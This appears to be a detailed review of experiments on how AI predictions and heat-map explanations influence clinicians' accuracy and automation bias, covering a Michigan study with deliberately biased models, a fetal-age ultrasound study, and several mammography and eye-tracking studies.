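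Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan ran an experiment on acute respiratory failure, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). It was a vignette study, in which clinicians make decisions about written or on-screen cases instead of real patients. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see AI predictions with or without heat maps, so one group received only the advice. They also deliberately made some of the predictions bad.

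The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat such patients in hospitals in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw heat maps and 231 did not. Each participant reviewed nine cases, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged separately whether the patient had each of the three diseases. The first two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included AI predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague.

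### Models with a planted bias

In three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a standard model trained to be reasonably accurate. In the other three, the prediction for one disease was biased and the predictions for the other two were standard. Each clinician saw only one of three biases. *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, describes these biases.

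| Disease | When the biased model gave it a high likelihood |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | Whenever the patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | Whenever the patient was 80 or older |
| COPD | Whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter |

These imitate shortcuts that a model can pick up from hospital data. For the pneumonia version, the team trained a model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs, and the researchers thought clinicians would notice. They had registered the hypothesis that biased models would lower clinicians' accuracy and that heat maps would help them recover part of the loss.

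The accuracies below come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The intervals are rough calculations from the numbers of clinicians and cases, with every judgement treated as independent. For the biased model, they cover only the disease that the bias affected.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline in points (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
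| Standard model, prediction alone | 75.9% | +2.9 (0 to 5) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2 to 7) |
| Biased model, prediction alone | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15 to −7) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13 to −5) |

Adding heat maps therefore raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model and about 2 points with the biased one. Healthcare Dive reports the second figure as 2.3 points and notes that it was not significant. By the same rough calculation, the true effect of heat maps on biased predictions could be anywhere from 3 points worse to 7 points better. Biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the heat maps recovered about a fifth of that.

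With the biased model, clinicians were slightly more accurate when they saw heat maps than when they didn't. If heat maps had anchored them to the AI's answer, their accuracy should have been lower. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against a large anchoring effect, but not against one of 2 or 3 points. It is also poor evidence that heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model.

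The 1.5 and 2.3 points can't serve as the gain and loss in the net-effect formula. The standard model was sometimes wrong, and the biased one was sometimes right, since some 80-year-olds do have pneumonia. The biased models erred only towards finding disease, and the clinicians' errors shifted the same way. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy fell mainly because of lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. On a ward, such errors would mean giving antibiotics or diuretics to patients who don't need them.

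### What a heat map contains

Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to make a heat map. Near its output, an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for one diagnosis, such as pneumonia, would change if each value in a grid rose slightly. It averages these rates over the grid to get one weight per pattern, multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together. It then sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray as colour. The colour shows where the patterns that raise the score are, but not what they are or why they raise it.

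*Artificial intelligence for early endometrial cancer diagnosis using multimodal clinical data* gives the calculation in two lines:

α<sub>k</sub> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> ∂y/∂A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

Heat map = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> A<sup>k</sup>)

Here y is the score for the diagnosis, A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the value of grid k at row i and column j, Z is the number of cells, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two grids have weights 0.5 and −0.2. If their values at the lung base are 4 and 1, the total is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the lung base is coloured. If their values at the shoulder are 1 and 5, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU replaces with zero, so the shoulder stays blank.

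Sometimes the reason for an error is in the training data, not in the image being classified. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The model then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause because the square was missing from the picture being explained. Medical images can also contain shortcuts that are hard to recognise. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) point out that a model can detect a patient's sex in a chest X-ray from cues that people can't see, so a person inspecting the heat map may not recognise the shortcut even when the map highlights the right place.

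One way to test whether the maps reflect the model is to hide the most highlighted parts of the image first and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this with a model that reads breast MRI scans. They summarised confidence over the whole process as an area, where lower is better. When they removed patches from the network's calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. When they painted the patches black instead, the scores were 0.347 and 0.355, so the same maps looked barely better than random. They trust the first version of the test more, because black patches are unlike anything the model has seen and probably disrupt its predictions wherever they are.

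On older benchmarks, heat maps located abnormalities less accurately than radiologists did, and the gap has persisted. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks of different designs on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on a benchmark from a second hospital. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM heat map fell inside the abnormality for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, since they changed almost completely when the researchers scrambled the last layer.

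Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a map can be used to identify individual wrong findings. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. At the hospital that supplied the training images, this measure barely distinguished right from wrong findings. In X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6% of the first network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half of these findings with the most chest-centred maps reduced that to 50.3%, but keeping the half in which the network was most confident reduced it to 42.1%.

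The measure is crude because it counts colour on the spine between the lungs as colour on the chest, a difference a doctor could notice. But there is also a mathematical reason to expect little from the map for one common type of network, whose score is an average of the weighted grids plus a constant. A class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, is that same score spread out over the image, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the score is right.

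Developers sometimes conclude more from heat maps than the maps can support. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) presents heat maps centred on lung tumours as validation that the model relies on clinically relevant features rather than spurious correlations. Such maps are encouraging, but a model can still be responding to a spurious feature in the same region as the tumour.

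### Would training have helped?

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model in the Michigan study was "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the disease, and that she had expected clinicians to notice this from the maps. That raises the question of why so few of them recovered from the model's errors.

AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics, so many weren't looking for this kind of fault. The bias also affected only one of the three predictions in a case, so a clinician who compared all three with the record would have found two that were no worse than usual.

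An odd map is also ambiguous. Colour on the spine might mean that the model has made an error, or that it has detected something people can't see, as models sometimes do. One sonographer in the Oxford experiment described below considered the second possibility for a part of the fetal skull that is hard to see on ultrasound, writing that "maybe the algorithm can" analyse it.

Even a clinician who correctly dismissed the map would learn only that the prediction was baseless. A map of an 80-year-old's bones doesn't show whether she has pneumonia, so the clinician would have to rely on unaided judgement, which was right 73% of the time. If clinicians anchored on anything, it was probably the high likelihood, which had already been on the screen by then.

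The clinicians might have done better if they had been taught to read heat maps. The 2023 experiment can't settle this, since no group received training, but Kayser and colleagues did find that doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays responded to the quality of a map. Training may well help with maps as crude as Michigan's. But if Chapagai and colleagues are right, many wrong answers come with maps that look much like those of right answers, and training wouldn't help doctors tell them apart. A hospital could look for biases like the planted ones more efficiently by inspecting maps from hundreds of patients before it buys the software, which is close to the auditing role that Ghassemi proposed.

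*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the Michigan team, gives some indirect evidence on the effect of experience. The researchers gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure with AI scores but no heat maps. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians' treatment decisions were correct 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI. Accuracy fell by 12 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, and still fell by 9 points among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for significance, and having used a tool before is not the same as having learned to interpret its explanations.

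As an alternative to explanations, the follow-up had the software hide its wrong predictions from a second group and display a message that it deferred to the clinician. This idealises Ghassemi's other proposal, which is to tell doctors when the model is likely to be wrong. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, but they also hid a few correct ones to make the filter less perfect.

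| Decisions where the AI was likely to mislead | No AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a disease the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a disease untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have assumed a disease was absent when the software showed no prediction for it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean this. The researchers also suggest that the predictions still on the screen made those diseases come to mind more easily. This is close to the mechanism Pham and colleagues propose, in which advice narrows the alternatives a doctor considers, and here it would have operated without any explanation.

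### Fetal age from a picture of the head

Participants in an Oxford experiment, published in 2025, did receive instruction. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, so none of the participants had trained to estimate age by eye.

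Each participant judged 65 images, spread fairly evenly from 13 to 42 weeks of pregnancy, in three stages at least a day apart. They first worked unaided, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its explanation. The model's estimate was a range of about two weeks.

The model was a deep prototype method, and its explanation showed comparisons between parts of the new image and parts of training images, with boxes and heat maps. Written instructions and a demonstration video explained the principle as "this looks like that". The comparisons are steps in the model's own calculation, so the objection that explanations are approximations computed afterwards has less force here. It still partly applies, because the four comparisons shown accounted for about 80% of the calculation on average.

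| Stage | Average error | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 23.5 days | 35% |
| With prediction | 15.7 days | 70% |
| With prediction and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% |

The prediction cut the average error by 7.8 days (p = 0.008). The explanation cut it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). That test treats the two stages as if different people took part in each. Testing each participant's own change instead gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% interval from roughly 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. So the explanation may have been quite useful or slightly harmful, and ten participants are too few to tell.

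Six of the ten improved when the explanation appeared, and four got worse. Three of the six improved by 5.9 to 7.1 days, and two of the four got worse by more than 4 days. The other five changes were smaller, and two of them were under half a day, which amounts to no change.

Participants' comments help explain the larger shifts. One participant wrote that seeing where the model was looking had raised their trust. Their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another lost interest in the model because of the explanations and stopped revealing its predictions. Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

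The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, far less than the unaided participants, so agreeing with it more often would tend to reduce errors, as with the arrows in Gaube's 2023 experiment. The explanation may therefore have given these two participants a reason to follow or ignore a good model overall, rather than a way to check individual estimates. A third participant fits this account less well, because their error also fell by 7.1 days although their agreement rose only from 29% to 37%, and they commented that the model had sometimes been "completely off". This participant may have used the explanation selectively or improved with practice.

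Nicolson and colleagues judged reliance by comparing the model's error on each image with the error in the participant's first estimate. Reliance was appropriate if the participant moved towards the model when it was closer to the truth, or did not move towards it when it was further away. If a sonographer guesses 30 weeks, the model's estimate is 26 and the truth is 27, then moving towards 26 is appropriate and staying at 30 is under-reliance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% when explanations were added, but the change was not significant. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, the opposite of what one would expect if explanations had anchored these clinicians.

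The measure counts any movement towards the model, however small. Someone who re-estimates the same image a day later will give a slightly different answer, and about half of these changes will be towards the model by chance. The weight of advice is less sensitive to this and shows a similar result. It averaged 0.65 with the prediction alone and 0.71 with the explanation added, so participants moved about two-thirds of the way to the model's answer in both stages.

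The fixed order is a more serious weakness than the choice of measure. Everyone saw the explanations last, after judging the images twice and seeing the predictions once. Practice or memory could have produced the 1.4-day gain, and boredom could have hidden a larger one. The fixed order also makes the individual differences hard to interpret, since some people would have improved and others worsened even if the third stage had repeated the second. A group that saw the predictions twice and never saw an explanation would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. The Michigan experiment avoided this problem by assigning different people to each condition, but its cases without AI always came first, so its comparisons with the baseline also include some effect of practice.

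Participants' confidence in their estimates rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale (p = 0.014), although their accuracy had not clearly improved. Their trust in the model did not rise and may have fallen. By the end, they were less comfortable with using such software in their own practice than they had been at the start.

People who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (the correlation between rated helpfulness and the fall in error was 0.74), but a correlation from ten people can depend heavily on one or two of them. Age, experience and prior opinion of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital would learn who benefits only after everyone had tried the software.

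A larger experiment on skin lesions also had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, a significant difference (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

The kind of explanation may account for some of the difference between experiments. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several studies, explanations built on examples or recognisable medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the software. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved only the opinions. The reviewers rate the evidence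 as methodologically fragile, and the Oxford study gives another reason for caution, because its explanations were built on examples but did not clearly improve estimates on average.

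## Mammograms with a suggested score and a heat map

Heat maps also accompany AI advice on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Radiologists summarise a mammogram with a score on the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), where 1 and 2 mean normal or harmless, 3 means uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. The score largely determines whether the patient goes back to routine screening, returns early for another look or has a biopsy, though it isn't a diagnosis.

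A wrong suggested score misleads even experienced radiologists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested score was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table's figures for each group's average experience with mammograms come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

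| Radiologists | Mammography experience | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at every experience level were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, but the more experienced ones did much better when it was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists had some grounds for deferring to the system. They gave its accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own scoring skill a 2, and they had just seen it get ten mammograms in a row right. But even radiologists with a decade of practice misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

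This experiment tests the effect of AI advice but doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The figure captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that readers could switch off the heat map, but every group had it, so the drop in accuracy reflects the score and the map together. Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so some of the errors might have happened anyway. Sánchez adds that the AI made 12 errors in 40 cases, a far higher rate than systems in clinical use.

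Dratsch suggested that teaching users how a system reasons could protect them from its errors. A month later, a team that included him published an experiment that varied how much of a system's supposed reasoning radiologists could see.

### A heat map and a bar chart, if readers wanted them

For *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used AI or older detection software. They all scored the same 15 mammograms on their own screens, giving each breast a separate score. Of the 30 suggested scores, eight were wrong, four too high and four too low, mostly by one point.

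Readers saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. One group could open nothing else, a second could also open a heat map, and a third could open the map and a bar chart. The chart showed how much features such as the patient's age and a lump's shape, margin and density had supposedly pushed the suggestion towards "harmless" or "malignant". No AI was involved, although the researchers told readers that the AI was real. A senior radiologist drew the maps and rated the features.

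Readers gave the right score 78% of the time when the suggested score was right, and a wrong score 72% of the time when it was wrong. Overall, they were right 64% of the time. A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right 73% of the time.

The radiologists had some ability to spot wrong suggestions. They departed from about a third of them, compared with a little over a fifth of the right ones. They erred in the same direction as the suggestion 73% of the time when it was too low and 58% of the time when it was too high. Errors on the low side are more worrying because a score that is too low can send a woman with cancer back to routine screening.

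The researchers counted any departure from the true score as an error, so some of these errors would not have changed a patient's care. A more recent breast-imaging experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, treats scores of 4 and 5 as the same answer because they have similar consequences for the patient.

Readers who followed a suggestion that was too high spent an average of 113 seconds on the mammogram, compared with 89 seconds for those who gave the right score despite a wrong suggestion and 79 seconds overall. The mammograms that took longer may have been harder, but the times also fit Pham and colleagues' idea that advice can misdirect even a careful search.

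Diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the study could have missed an effect of explanations. The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups (four of them for a test of attitudes, described below), with about 13 readers and 105 wrong suggestions per group. By a rough calculation that treats every score as independent, two groups could differ by 12 percentage points in how often they rejected wrong suggestions without the difference being significant. Explanations could also have reduced errors when suggestions were right and increased them when suggestions were wrong, leaving overall error about the same.

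The way the researchers averaged errors may have hidden further effects. When they compared readers with more and less experience of AI, they reported average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 points. But 36% of all scores were off by at least one point, so the average size of an error must have been at least 0.36 points. The reported averages can be so small only if scores that were too high cancelled scores that were too low. If the researchers compared the explanation groups in the same way, their averages would not have shown whether a heat map made both kinds of error more common.

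The experiment provides even less evidence about the bar chart, since the radiologists opened it for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they could. Cinà and colleagues expected numerical inputs to be easier to check than images, but these radiologists evidently preferred the image. The chart's design may have put them off, because they had to hover over a small information field to see it and it closed automatically after ten seconds.

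### A study in which heat maps halved over-reliance

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, found a large benefit from heat maps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first unaided, then with an AI's suggested score, and finally with the score and a Grad-CAM heat map, with at least a month between readings. The researchers shifted 30% of the suggested scores by one category without telling the radiologists.

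AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the suggestion before making their own decision, they followed the altered score in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without a heat map and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with one. When they scored the mammogram first, they wrongly revised their score in 33.9% of readings without a heat map and 17.2% with one. This direct comparison with advice alone strongly suggests that heat maps help radiologists catch errors.

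Some of the improvement could come from practice, though, as in the Oxford experiment on fetal age. Everyone saw the heat maps last, after reading the same mammograms twice. The effect is also smaller in the researchers' adjusted analysis, where the odds of following a wrong suggestion were 0.56 times their previous level. That would mean a fall from 36% to about 24%.

The altered scores may also not have matched their heat maps. Grad-CAM shows what influenced the model's score, but the researchers changed these scores afterwards. If they left the maps unchanged, a radiologist might have seen a suspicious score beside a map that fitted a harmless score. When a model makes its own mistake, the score and the map come from the same faulty calculation, so this mismatch may not occur.

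A heat map that readers doubt can also lead them to reject correct advice. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lump that eight readers had first judged harmless. The AI correctly called it malignant, but seven of the eight thought its heat map centred on the wrong region, and seven kept their original answer. This is a single case that the researchers picked out as controversial, but it is consistent with what Kayser and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

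### Videos for and against AI

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used their other four groups to test whether a reader's attitude to AI matters. All four could open the heat map and the bar chart. Before starting, one group watched a video about what AI can do for diagnosis, another watched one about its pitfalls, a third watched one covering both, and the fourth watched nothing. The videos featured authorities on medical AI. Some scholars had proposed that a mixed attitude would work best, because a reader with both hopes and doubts would examine each suggestion critically.

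Error did not differ significantly between these groups either. The paper reports that correct scores given without opening the suggestion had a relative frequency of 1% after the positive video, 6% after the negative one and 25% after the mixed one. So the warning about pitfalls does not seem to have made readers ignore the AI. But with about 13 readers in each group, two or three people who never clicked the button could produce this pattern.

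The group that watched no video had the same conditions as the group in the first part that could open both explanations, so comparing these two of the seven groups helps show how much the patterns mean. One rare pattern, scoring too high after a suggestion that was too low, occurred in the group from the first part but never in the no-video group. The paper also notes that 96% of cases in which readers scored too low despite a correct suggestion came from people who had not watched the positive video. That figure is less striking given that about 86% of all readers had not watched it.

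The researchers suggest that a general message about AI had little effect compared with the actual images, maps and suggestions. Longer training may not be enough either, because a reader who knows that AI makes mistakes still has to work out which suggestions are wrong. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language model advice with serious errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without the errors. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm.

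### Opening the heat map first

In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, readers opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they could, and kept it open for about 13% of the reading time, or roughly ten seconds. They opened the map before the suggestion in 52% of all cases and after it in 9%. They tended to open the suggestion in the second half of their time on a mammogram.

This order could be a sign of independent checking. A radiologist might examine the mammogram, open the map to see whether they had missed a spot, settle on a score and only then compare it with the AI's.

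But the map could also have anchored radiologists. The researchers suggest that heat maps may serve as a shortcut, letting radiologists concentrate on the marked areas and ignore the rest. The maps also showed the probability of malignancy. Green meant no malignant tissue, yellow a low probability of it and red a high one, so a red patch came close to suggesting a score of 4 or 5. A radiologist who opened the map first had already seen much of the advice, and the score would then have seemed to confirm it.

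Other experiments suggest that both things happen. In the experiment by Rainey and colleagues, participants always saw the heat map before the AI's diagnosis. Their accuracy on abnormal examinations fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the map, so the map alone changed some answers for the worse. Accuracy then rose to 72.4% after they saw the diagnosis. However, students said 19.8% of the time, and radiographers 11.0%, that the map had made them reconsider without changing their answer, which sounds more like checking.

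Radiology residents gave similarly mixed reasons in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. When they changed a score after seeing AI output, they said about equally often that the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust. However, people don't always know why they changed their minds.

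Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues already have some data that would help distinguish checking from anchoring. Their software recorded when readers entered a first score, how often they changed it and when they opened the map. If readers mostly entered their first score before opening the map and didn't change it afterwards, checking would be the more likely explanation. Anchoring would be more likely if they usually waited for the map and then entered a score that matched its colours. These records can't settle the question, because a radiologist may form an opinion well before clicking on a score.

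A new experiment could require readers to score each mammogram before seeing any AI output, again after seeing the heat map, and again after seeing the suggested score. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) uses part of this design with X-rays of joints. It records the reader's first diagnosis and confidence in it, but then shows the AI's prediction and heat map together, so the map's effect can't be separated from the prediction's.

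Some of the maps would also have to be wrong, independently of whether the suggested score was wrong. Suppose a mammogram shows a small cancer near the armpit and the map marks a harmless patch lower down. A radiologist who uses the map as a check would look at the patch, dismiss it and keep the original score. An anchored radiologist would lower the score, or never examine the armpit side properly. An eye tracker could help identify radiologists who neglect that side. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI support spend less time looking at the unsuspicious parts of the breast. The researchers would also have to assign the order at random, because radiologists who choose to open the map first may differ in how carefully they read.

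## Where radiologists look when AI marks the image

A radiologist who misses a small cancer near the armpit may never have looked there, or may have looked at it and judged it harmless. The written report is the same in both cases, but an eye tracker can help distinguish them. The tracker described in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* is a small camera-based device with two infrared lights that sits in front of the screen. At least 60 times a second, trackers like this estimate which point on the screen the radiologist is looking at. Software then groups these points into fixations and separates them from saccades, the quick jumps between fixations.

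Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, uses gaze recordings to sort missed cancers by how long the radiologist looked at them. If the gaze never reached the cancer, the miss is a search error. If it rested there for a second or less, the miss is a recognition error, and if it rested there longer, the miss is a decision error. The one-second limit is a convention, and a long look doesn't prove that the radiologist noticed anything. People also see a little to the side of a fixation, so Gommers counts a small circle around each fixation as covered.

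A mark on an image, such as a circle on a mammogram, is both advice and a local explanation. It flags something the AI found suspicious and shows which part of the image led the AI to rate the examination as risky. Most eye-tracking experiments compare reading with such marks to reading without AI, so they measure the effect of the whole display. A radiologist who looks longer at a circled lump may be responding to the circle, to the score beside it, or just to the knowledge that software has read the image.

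### More time on the cancer, less of the breast covered

The thesis includes the full version of *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), in which 12 Dutch screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. They read the set unaided and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara displayed its risk category for the whole examination (low to very high) from the start. Its marks on the image and their suspicion scores appeared only if the radiologist clicked a button.

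| Measure | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Women with cancer recalled for more tests | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Women without cancer not recalled | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |

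Only the differences in the area under the curve, the breast area covered and the time spent on the cancer were statistically significant, though the rise in recalled cancers came close (p = 0.06). With AI, 10 of the 12 radiologists covered less of the breast, and none had a lower area under the curve.

The researchers see this as a more efficient search. Experienced radiologists also tend to look at less of an image than beginners and still do better. But the researchers warn that radiologists who look at less of the image could miss cancers that the AI doesn't detect.

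If marks pulled radiologists' eyes away from cancers, search errors should have increased. Multiplying the published percentages by the number of misses gives these approximate counts, out of 900 readings of mammograms with cancer.

| How long the radiologist looked at the missed cancer | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (search error) | 21 | 10 |
| One second or less (recognition error) | 50 | 24 |
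| More than one second (decision error) | 94 | 81 |
| All missed cancers | 165 | 115 |

All three kinds of error fell. The fall in search and recognition errors is consistent with the AI directing radiologists to cancers they would otherwise have passed over. But each kind's share of the errors did not change significantly, so it isn't clear that the AI helped more with looking than with judging.

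This is reassuring about cases where the AI marks the right place, but it provides little evidence about cancers the AI misses, because the AI was extremely good on this set. By itself, it had an area under the curve of 0.99, better than the radiologists achieved with its help, and it put none of the 75 cancers in its lowest risk category. It rated four cancers as intermediate, and radiologists recalled those women in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. For one of the four, recalls fell from eight radiologists to four. These numbers are tiny, but the drop is in the direction the researchers were worried about.

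When the AI was available, radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast before opening the marks and 4.7% afterwards. The researchers conclude that keeping the marks behind a button lets radiologists start with their own search. That may be right, since they took about as long to reach the cancer as they did without AI. But 7.5% is well below the 11.1% they covered unaided. They may have opened the marks before finishing their usual search, or the risk category may have shortened it. The two figures may also come from different examinations, because radiologists didn't necessarily open the marks every time.

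Reading times suggest that the AI's risk category influenced how radiologists read. They spent 20.1 seconds on examinations the AI rated low risk, down from 25.1 seconds without AI, and 47.2 seconds on those it rated medium-high, up from 36.7.

### When the AI misses the cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a test set with many AI errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they read them again with an AI system that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The AI missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 mammograms without cancer. It correctly marked the other 26 cancers and left the other six mammograms unmarked.

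| Measure (median, except for fixations) | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for the 14 false alarms | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on the missed cancers' mammograms | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers detected. The typical reader found 10 of the 14 cancers unaided but five or six with the AI. Both changes in accuracy were very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a change in fixations was weaker (p = 0.03).

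The rate of fixations fell by only about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who still attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". Filippo Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, in AuntMinnieEurope, also treats the gaze data as the explanation.

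AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports median reading times ranging from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. At 30 seconds per mammogram, 0.03 fewer fixations per second comes to roughly one fewer fixation per mammogram, or about 13 over all 14. Losing those 13 could matter a lot if they would all have landed on the four or five cancers that the reader no longer found, since each cancer would have lost about three fixations, but it could hardly matter if they would have landed anywhere on the breast. An average rate doesn't show where the lost fixations would have landed. Testing the gaze explanation would take a count of fixations on each missed cancer, like the one in the Dutch experiment.

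Radiologists may also fixate less on a cancer because they have already dismissed it, rather than dismiss it because they looked less. A radiologist who suspects a cancer usually goes back to it, compares it with the other view and checks its edges, all of which adds fixations, whereas one who has decided the spot is harmless moves on.

The Dutch counts make this more plausible. Even without AI, radiologists had looked at about 87% of the cancers they missed, and at 57% for more than a second. If British readers behave similarly, many probably saw the abnormality and took the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it. This would still be automation bias, but the harm would come from how readers judged the abnormality rather than where they looked.

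The fixation rate is also oddly low. At 0.47 fixations per second, each lasting a little over half a second, fixations take up only about a quarter of the reading time. In an earlier experiment in Gommers's thesis, radiologists made about 53 fixations in 28 seconds, four times that rate. AuntMinnie describes the British measure as maintained gaze over specific areas of the image, so it may leave out much of the looking, and a change in brief glances could have gone unrecorded.

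Taib and colleagues also report that fixations became slightly shorter when the AI raised a false alarm, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie attaches these figures to the missed cancers, but Hall reports them as the researchers do and quotes the researchers as inferring a more superficial review of false marks. A difference of 0.02 seconds is weak evidence for that inference.

### False marks and fewer false alarms

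Readers recalled fewer healthy women when the AI falsely marked their images, raising specificity from 21% to 39%. Simple anchoring should have had the opposite effect. Readers also recalled fewer women when the AI missed a cancer, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session. Their sensitivity for the 26 correctly marked cancers would help test this, because a general reluctance would have lowered it too.

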